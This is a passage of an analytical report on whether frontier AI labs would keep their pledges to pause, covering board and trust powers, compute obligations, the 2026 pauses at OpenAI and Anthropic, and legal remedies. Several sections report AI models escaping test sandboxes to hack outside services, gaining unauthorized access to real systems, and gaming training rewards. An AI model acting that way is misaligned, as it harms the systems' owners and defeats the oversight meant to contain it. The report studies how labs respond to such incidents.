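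A court will accept a decision by a company's directors if they informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it. Anthropic's directors could therefore order a pause they expected to cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, provided they had a reasonable case that it would protect the public.

The directors could also decide to continue. Delaware law requires them to balance the three interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. A board that considered a serious risk, noted that rivals were close behind and voted to carry on would probably have met its duty. Directors who refuse to pause therefore cannot truthfully claim that they had to put profit first, but the law does not compel them to pause.

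Even that freedom is a limited advantage. An ordinary company's board can usually defend an expensive precaution as in the shareholders' long-term interest, because a disaster could ruin the business. Public benefit status matters most when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders and the company would make more money by taking the risk.

Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny holding. But investors can use this right to oppose a pause as easily as to seek one. Members of the public who own no shares can't use it, even though the law requires directors to consider their interests.

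### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Enforcing the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust is much harder for outside shareholders. Sharma sets out the conditions:

- An investor, or a group acting together, must hold at least 10% of the voting power of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares". The count leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.
- They must have held that much continuously for at least a year.
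- They must keep at least that much until the lawsuit ends.

By a rough calculation, buying enough shares to meet the 10% condition would have cost up to about $90 billion at the offer price of $83. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of them without votes, which leaves at most about 11 billion voting shares. The true cost would have been somewhat lower, because other suppliers also hold non-voting stock. Someone who bought shares on the day of the listing could not qualify before November 2027.

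The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company each have the right to enforce the agreement, so in practice the people able to go to court are mostly those it governs. The trustees could sue if the founders ignored the trust, but if both groups quietly agreed to neglect it, almost nobody else could object in court.

Winning such a case could make the parties follow the trust agreement, for instance by letting the trustees fill a board seat. That would not produce a pause either, because the new directors would still have to decide what to do about the model.

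### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's in three respects, at least in writing. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change. Each agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

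- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under these terms.
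- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On safety questions, Anthropic's directors balance profit against other interests, while OpenAI's are not allowed to consider it. OpenAI also has a committee that can stop a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trust would first have to replace the board or persuade the chief executive. Public officials can hold OpenAI to its terms, but Sharma lists no public official among the parties who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement.

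The committee's express power to halt covers only releases. It can also require safeguards while OpenAI is developing a model, and could perhaps make them so demanding that training had to stop, but the conditions do not mention pausing training. For a training pause, an assessor has to rely on the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides.

The Foundation is only partly independent of the company. When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI had until October 2026 to meet the requirement for two separate directors, so an assessor should check that it did. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company when the structure changed, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Its directors would know that a long pause could shrink the charity's funds.

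An attorney general can act only on what the office learns. If executives misled the committee about a test, officials might not find out for months. The conditions are most useful in an open dispute, where the committee orders a halt and the company defies it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

At Google, Meta and xAI, one or two people control most of the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together control just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls well over half at Meta, and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

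Concentrated control would make a pause simple to carry out. If Zuckerberg decided to stop training a model, no investor could vote him out. But nobody could force him to pause either, and he could end a pause as easily as he began it. Google and Meta have internal bodies that review risky models and may influence decisions. But a controlling shareholder can replace the directors those bodies ultimately answer to, so the credibility of these companies' pledges depends on a few individuals.

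Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their directors would have to justify a pause as good for shareholders in the long run. That shouldn't be difficult if the alternative were a serious accident.

### November 2023: a board against its staff and a supplier

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had clear authority to do this because they ran the non-profit that controlled the business. No investor had a seat on the board.

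Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers. Within days of Altman's dismissal, it offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, which forced the board to reverse its decision. OpenAI announced Altman's return five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

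Money was part of the reason, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many staff also admired Altman and did not understand why he had gone, because the board gave them hardly any explanation. If they left, Microsoft could offer them salaries and the computing power to continue the same work.

The episode is good evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail if the staff side with him and a supplier is ready to hire them. Microsoft didn't need a vote, because the directors could not run the company without its researchers and so had little to bargain with.

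OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a pause. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal. But WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to review the events, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Either way, the board removed a popular leader rather than delaying a model. Directors who ordered a pause could leave the chief executive in place, show the staff the test results and keep paying everyone. OpenAI also had far smaller compute obligations in 2023, so the episode doesn't show how creditors would behave.

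Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension investments. Unilever later sold the Israeli business over the objections of the board, which was still in place.

#### Whether the same could happen at Anthropic

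Google, Amazon and Microsoft already run Claude on their machines, and any of them could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in 2023. Employees who accepted would lose their Class E votes but could generally keep the ordinary shares they already owned and sell them on the stock market once any restrictions end. Leaving may therefore cost them less than it would have cost OpenAI's staff, who were waiting for a private sale.

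The outcome would probably depend on which side the founders took. If Amodei ordered a pause, the events of 2023 suggest that many employees would follow him, and investors could not vote him out. If the trust's directors ordered one against his wishes, they would be in much the same position as OpenAI's old board. Their chances would be better with clear evidence, a public explanation ready and support from some of the founders.

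### Who can act alone, who can replace them and who is paid in stock

An assessor should ask who can stop a model without anyone else's consent, who can replace that person, and who would lose money. The answers for the five companies are:

| Lab | Who can order a stop | Who can replace them | Who would lose money if the company's value fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer, or a majority of the board | The board replaces executives, and the trust can replace most of the board | Founders, executives, staff and suppliers, but not trustees |
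| OpenAI | The chief executive, or the Safety and Security Committee for a release | The Foundation's board | Staff, investors and the Foundation |
| Google | Executives, or Page and Brin through the board | Page and Brin | Page, Brin, executives and staff |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent | Zuckerberg, executives and staff |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody without his consent | Musk, executives and staff |

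It also matters whether each person in the second column can keep a pause going. A chief executive who can order a pause alone can usually end it alone. An assessor should find out whether restarting needs the same approvals as stopping, and who settles a disagreement. Vacant seats and the rules for approving new appointments matter too, as Anthropic's six-member board showed.

Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $4 billion. If a pause cut the share price by a third, each founder would lose more than $6 billion on paper, but only about $1.3 billion of that would be money they plan to keep. The pledges therefore reduce the founders' personal financial incentive to avoid a pause, though a founder who cares about the charities might still want to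 protect the money promised to them.

Executives who are not founders may stand to lose a larger share of their wealth if the share price falls. Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on 27 November, eight days after the listing, according to *Form 4*, a disclosure that company insiders must file when they trade (Rao, 2026). Rao still had about 2 million shares and options on another 11 million, so a $30 fall in the share price, about a third, would cost Rao nearly $400 million. Selling stock after a listing is normal and is not evidence about Rao's judgment. But the finance chief would normally tell the board what a pause would cost, so the directors should have someone without such a stake check the estimate.

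When directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against the public good, Delaware law doesn't treat their owning shares in the company as a conflict of interest by itself. An assessor can apply a stricter standard and ask how much of each director's pay comes in stock. Anthropic's filing includes its terms for directors' pay, so part of the answer is public. Among the people involved in its decisions about a pause, Anthropic requires only the trustees to have no financial interest, and they cannot order a pause themselves.

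## Comparing the pledge with what labs have done

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work or a model in 2026, when they already had large compute obligations. These cases show what each lab was willing to give up, which the wording of a policy can't show.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Did a pledge require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | General release, for nine weeks | No |
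| OpenAI's training, July 2026 | Its models escaped a test and hacked other companies | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer 2026 | Its models got into real computer systems during tests | Some tests and higher-risk training, for up to several weeks | Anthropic cites no requirement |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Parts of its development, and its release, for about four weeks | Yes, and it may have required more |

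Neither company has published what any of these decisions cost in dollars.

### OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released.

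In response, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on its latest models intended for release.

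The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted this run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments. If the hold began around 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach, it lasted more than five weeks. OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the slowdown had started (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the dates. Existing products stayed on sale throughout, which makes this a partial training pause.

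Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause, but the company didn't say in its posts who made the decision. It could have been Altman, the internal safety group or the Foundation's committee.

OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum, but its budget allows a rough estimate. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $1.9 billion every two weeks. By Dylan Patel's usual split, 10% of compute spending goes to developing the actual models and 50% to research. Leaving machines idle for two weeks would have wasted about $0.2 billion if only model development had stopped, and about $1.2 billion if all research had stopped too. Smaller-scale training continued, so the true figure was probably well below $1.2 billion, which is itself only about 2% of the year's compute budget.

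The safeguards OpenAI added could cost more than the pause in the long run. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so monitoring work that uses $1 billion of compute would cost about another $200 million.

OpenAI paused even though it had signed more than $1 trillion of infrastructure deals by then, and its pledge does not appear to have required the pause. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level in July. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

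In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argues that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people who worked on safety had recently left.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model comes closest to a case of a lab keeping a pause pledge. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the unreleased model. A test result triggered the delay rather than an accident, since Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official said OpenAI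 had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later it gave Astra to a limited set of organizations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow within days (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The delay lasted 27 days.

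OpenAI published some evidence that it had used the time well. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July breach. The test gave a model a very hard task, which it could abandon to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

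The company also gave up some sales. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, although Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers selling AI for cyber defense a critical source of revenue. It accepted the delay while Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which Willison calls Astra's clear competitor.

However, OpenAI may have done less than it promised. Its framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level, but some of Astra's training and testing continued in August, and the large run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before OpenAI announced that the model was Critical. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is enough to end the halt. But it explained which safeguards a Critical hacking model needed in the same post in which it said Astra had them, so outsiders had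 no earlier standard to judge it by.

The case is decent evidence that a scaling policy can delay a valuable model by a month, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had still been failing in December.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, although no incident had forced it to hold the model back. During testing, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. In February, Anthropic had also delayed wide internal use of an early version for 24 hours to check whether it might damage the company's systems.

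A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its pledge required, but the case doesn't test whether it would keep the pledge.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners it lists include Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and four companies that supply it with compute: Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It added about 150 organizations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

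Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Selected customers had Mythos throughout those nine weeks, so Anthropic had restricted its release rather than paused it.

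Anthropic would presumably have earned more by selling Mythos widely, if it had enough computers to run it. The lost revenue is hard to see in its results because its revenue was growing so fast that spring. Anthropic had signed its Microsoft and Google contracts by April and signed with Amazon that month, but no published figure shows its total obligations at the time.

#### Marketing and scarcity as explanations

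Some observers suspect that Anthropic held Mythos back to make it look powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who regard the company's warnings as scare-mongering for marketing, and notes that a public version followed within about two months. *Behold Mythos!* mentions a similar suspicion, but considers it reasonable that Anthropic in June gave the full model to a few users and a version with safeguards to everyone else.

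Outside evidence suggests the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic also reports that its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity, since a dangerous model can also help a company's reputation.

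A shortage of compute could also have made it easier for Anthropic to restrict Mythos, since a lab that can't run a large model for everyone loses little by limiting it to 50 organizations. Anthropic signed its first SpaceX contract in May and released Fable 5 with new safeguards in June, which fits the compute and safety explanations equally well. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work, because it could have sold Mythos to anyone at a high price instead.

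### Pauses that Anthropic disclosed later

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside tester had left internet access on by mistake, and the models were running without their usual hacking safeguards for the test. Anthropic reported the incidents on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

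On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed under new monitoring by the time of the disclosure.

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports both this statement and the later disclosure that Anthropic had paused some training. The two are compatible, since the first was about whether the models' abilities required a pause and the second was about repairing particular tests and training tasks. But readers in mid-August could easily have concluded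 that Anthropic was continuing as normal.

The same post revealed older decisions that no public incident had prompted:

- In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task.
- In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them.
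- Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic says the security effort came from its security team, which suggests that staff below the chief executive can start a change of priorities that takes time away from product work. Anthropic made this change in the same month it signed its contract with Amazon, and it was not responding to a public embarrassment.

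These decisions also made commercial sense, because broken training tasks produce worse models and better security protects trade secrets. They show that Anthropic will accept delays to fix problems it considers serious, but they don't show what it would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

METR has since agreed to investigate the July incidents for an initial eight weeks. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. With this access, METR could find out whether Anthropic's account of its pauses is complete.

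### Going ahead with something missing

Labs have also released models without tests or reports that outsiders had reason to expect. On 1 September, the day after Anthropic described its improvements, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has not publicly explained why. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the company had previously given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development.

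This probably didn't break a promise, because no known clause in Anthropic's policy requires British testing. But it removed an independent check on a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after the institute had reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model.

Critics have also accused Anthropic of publishing its risk discussion of Mythos Preview late. The policy requires such a discussion when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, but some partners appear to have had the model for weeks by then. Whether that breached the policy depends on whether giving a model to selected companies counts as public deployment.

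Other labs have also been late with reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card, the standard summary of a model's tests and risks. Google called the release experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. xAI promised a final version of its safety framework by May 2025 but didn't publish it until August. Publishing a document on time costs almost nothing, so debt can't explain these delays. They suggest haste or a lack of interest, which should lower confidence that these companies would keep a much more expensive promise to pause.

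#### Safeguards the labs did not know were missing

Some of the gaps were in training, and the labs had not noticed them. OpenAI admits that before July it did not monitor all the training runs and internal uses in which its models had tools. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection in its hacking tests. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also admitted in its August report that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

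A pause pledge does nothing in such cases, because a lab that wrongly believes its safeguards work has no reason to stop. Both companies deserve credit for publishing these failures, but the failures are also a reason to assess how well a lab can detect a missing safeguard, as well as whether it would act honestly when it finds one.

### What the cases can prove

Most of the known training pauses followed an incident. A lab that keeps training after a public hack risks losing staff and customers and attracting regulators, so pausing may be less harmful to the lab. It also has a specific fault to fix and can resume once that is done. A lab that stops because a model has reached a threshold may have had no accident, face no public pressure to stop, and not know how long the missing safeguard will take to develop.

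Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, points out that both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more careful, without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

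Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until the 2023 crisis, took a more favorable view. She argued that slowing down means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, a four-week delay can be a complete success. So far, though, each lab has decided for itself when it had taken enough time.

The sample is also incomplete. Anthropic's February and April decisions became public only at the end of August, in a post about something else, and labs may have made other pauses that they never mentioned. If so, counting only the public cases would make labs look less careful than they are. But outsiders are even less likely to hear about cases where a threshold was close, somebody proposed a pause and the lab carried on. They can't calculate how often labs keep their pledges without knowing how often a pause was due.

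A model that never goes on sale is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report covers two models that it doesn't expect to release widely, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic may be holding that model back for safety, or because it is more useful for internal research. An outsider who counted this as restraint could be giving Anthropic credit for using the model to speed up its own work.

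### Whether restraint became rarer as the bills grew

Judging only by public cases, restraint became more common as compute obligations grew. All four cases in the table date from 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed some of their largest contracts. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally, so its conduct and its written policy moved in opposite directions.

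But the models also became much more dangerous in 2026, so labs had more occasions to hold back. A lab that paused after half of its serious warnings in 2024 and a fifth of them in 2026 would still have paused more times in 2026 if it had received more than two and a half times as many warnings. The public record doesn't include the number of warnings, so we can't tell from it whether debt made labs less willing to stop.

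The length of the delays is weak evidence of the opposite trend. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. At the time, it had no large compute obligations and almost no revenue to lose. In 2026, it released Astra, a far more dangerous model, less than four weeks after first suspecting that the model was Critical. But OpenAI also had better safeguards and tests by 2026, and much stronger competitors, so these two cases can't show that compute obligations shortened the delay.

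The record is weak evidence of how a lab would handle an expensive pause, because every stop in 2026 was short or partial and left the lab's existing products on sale. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify that its models are safe.

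## Making a pause pledge more credible

Before the condition is met, a lab can make its pledge more credible by reducing what it would lose by pausing or increasing what it would lose by continuing. It can take some of these steps alone, but others depend on governments, investors or rival labs.

### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma, who helps write international AI standards, suggests that boards judge a safety promise by asking who has the authority to pause, where the money for the delay would come from, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

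The company should name who can impose a pause and who can override it, and write down what evidence triggers a pause and what has to change before work restarts. Anthropic and OpenAI have done some of this. Anthropic's policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Neither company makes clear who has to agree before paused training resumes.

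The finance chief would model a 90-day delay before each launch, including the computing bills that would continue, the company's duties to customers, and the effect on cash, pay and the forecasts it has given investors. No lab is known to have published such a model. The result would be reassuring for Anthropic, since a training pause would cost it roughly $5 billion.

Ninety days is too short to expose the real danger, because a company that would run out of money in the thirteenth month of a pause would still pass. Sharma calls the period a stress test, not a standard, so a board could also ask for a 12-month version that uses the bills due in 2029 and assumes flat sales. On those assumptions, Anthropic would burn about $77 billion.

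Under Sharma's proposal, managers would have to report a bypassed safeguard promptly to a board committee and follow a plan to correct it, with penalties for unauthorized overrides. Sharma also wants business customers to negotiate for notice when a lab changes a protection it promised them, a right to have the problem fixed, and a way out of the contract. Most of Anthropic's customers can already leave quickly, so notice matters most to them. A right to leave would matter more to a customer on a multi-year contract, and it would give the lab a financial reason to keep the safeguard.

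A company could do all of this on paper and still not pause, because its board can change the rules it wrote. Setting money aside in advance is harder to fake than adopting written rules.

### A reserve for pauses

Anthropic's 2023 promise to make sure it could afford a pause has lapsed, and no other large lab has made a similar promise. A better version would specify the kind of pause and its length. For example, a lab could promise to hold enough cash to pay next year's compute bill during a 12-month training pause.

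For Anthropic, the required reserve would be about $31 billion today, an eighth of its savings. The company would have to recalculate it before signing each new compute contract. A firm contract for $10 billion a year would add $10 billion to the reserve, unless the new machines also brought in sales during a pause. The main benefit may be that someone has to think about a pause while the company can still decline the contract.

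A $31 billion reserve would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion a year if it raised the money at 9%, the interest rate on its Broadcom notes, and earned 4% on safe investments. That is a little over 2% of its annualized third-quarter sales. Shareholders might complain, but this is cheap insurance against having to break the company's best-known promise.

The harder objection is that executives who don't want to pause can spend the reserve on something else. Anthropic could guard against this by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to use the money for anything except a pause. The trustees have no financial stake, so they would have little reason to approve other uses. Even then, the reserve would only pay bills and wouldn't bring back customers who had left for a newer model.

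### Pause clauses in compute contracts

A lab could also negotiate smaller bills during a pause. A contract might let it postpone its minimum payments for a few months, or hand capacity back for the supplier to rent to someone else. Anthropic owes roughly $18 billion for three months of early 2027. Postponing that payment for one year at 9% interest would cost it about $1.6 billion.

Anthropic's right to pay Broadcom with notes works in a similar way, although it has nothing to do with safety. No lab is known to have a pause clause.

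Suppliers have good reasons to refuse contracts that let a lab stop paying during a pause. Many of them borrow to build data centers, and their lenders want the tenant to keep paying whatever it decides to do. Lenders would charge more if the lab could stop paying, and the supplier would pass that cost on to the lab. Anthropic already pays significantly more for short-term compute, which is easier to leave, than for compute under long contracts.

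The clause would also give a lab with weak sales a reason to call its financial trouble a safety pause. To prevent this, the contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm that the lab's published condition had been met and that training had stopped. The supplier would then have its own reason to want an honest test.

### When the government orders the pause

A government order to pause would give a lab a somewhat better case for not paying for compute than a voluntary pause would, but the closest precedents are discouraging. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the clothing chain Gap stopped paying rent on stores in Manhattan after New York ordered shops to close. A federal court ruled in 2021 that it still owed the money. In Massachusetts the same year, however, a court excused the Caffè Nero chain from rent for the months when the state banned indoor dining, partly because the lease allowed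 the building to be used only as a café.

Compute contracts probably look more like Gap's lease. A lab can use the machines for training, research or serving customers, so an order stopping one of these uses would still allow the others. A lab ordered to withdraw every model would be closer to the café's position, and closer still if its contract let it run only its own models and barred it from renting out the machines.

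The only partial test so far came when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Published accounts mention no relief on Anthropic's compute bills. The company would have had a weak case for relief because it still had older models to sell.

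A lab's compute contracts could include a change-of-law clause. Such clauses are common in long infrastructure contracts and set in advance who bears the cost if a new law makes the project less useful. A lab with one would save money if the government ordered a pause, but not if the lab paused voluntarily, so it might ask the government for an order. That could produce a pause, but it would also give the lab a reason to wait for officials while the danger grew.

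### Pay that doesn't depend on a launch

Staff who lose money when a model is late have a reason to argue that it is safe. The simplest remedy is not to tie bonuses to release dates or revenue targets, especially for the people who run safety tests and the executives who judge the results. Sharma's 90-day model includes pay partly for this reason.

No lab is known to have adopted such a rule. Anthropic has two partial substitutes: its trustees hold no stock, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Neither covers ordinary employees, and changing next year's bonus would do little to offset a fall in the value of the shares they already own.

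A lab could instead take money back from people who break the rules. The US stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct. A board could extend its recovery policy to executives who release a model without the required approval. This would make evading a pause expensive for them, though it wouldn't make anyone want one.

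### What the law does to a lab that breaks its framework

California's SB 53 made some safety promises enforceable. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general can sue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to a legislative bill analysis.

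New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When the governor signed it, the state said the fines were for failing to submit reports or making false statements, so a lab that breaks a pause pledge runs the most risk under the act if it also hides the breach.

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, though not for breaking a pledge as such. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice expects them to follow a written framework. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

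The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, which came to about $184 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more | Up to 11 days |

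If California treated each day of a three-month breach as a separate violation, the fines would total about $90 million, or half a day of Anthropic's sales. The maximum European fine would be roughly $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, but less in practice because the Commission uses the previous year's sales and Anthropic is growing fast. A year-long training pause would cost the company at least $23 billion in sales, so a lab that cared only about money would pay any of these fines and keep training.

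The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, losing them would cost the company about $14 billion a year, seven times the fine. But officials would have to be willing to deprive European businesses of a model they use.

A more basic weakness of these laws is that a state can enforce only what the lab has written in the legally required document. Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's promise to halt development are both outside that document. Enforcement may even encourage labs to leave precise commitments out, because a vague promise is legally safer. California also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

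The laws may still help by making breaches public. A suit by an attorney general would force a lab to produce internal emails and test results, which could hurt the lab more than a $1 million penalty. However, according to the California analysis, lawmakers removed the duty to publish risk assessments of models used only inside a company. The state receives confidential summaries instead, so outsiders will learn least about the models a training pause would most likely involve.

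### Liability for misleading investors

Once a lab sells shares to the public, it can be sued over what its prospectus says about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can generally claim the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price.

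Investors bought about $91.6 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering, so if the price fell to a third below the offer price, roughly $30 billion would be at stake in a lawsuit. Most such cases settle for far less. Claims over the prospectus also expire within three years of the offering, and investors suing over later statements usually have to show intent or recklessness.

Securities law punishes false statements, not a failure to pause. According to Sharma, Anthropic told investors that its assessments "may lead" it to delay or withhold a model, which would be hard to prove false even if the company never delayed one. Investors must also show a loss, so if a lab ignored its own threshold and its share price rose, they would have no claim until an accident or a leak brought the price down.

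Telling shareholders that the company might hold a model back for safety can protect a lab from liability if it does pause, because they could hardly say it had deceived them. A lab that wanted room to pause would therefore describe its conditions for pausing in detail and estimate the cost. This would put the lab on record with people who can sue, which a scaling policy does not do.

### The New York City comptroller's letter

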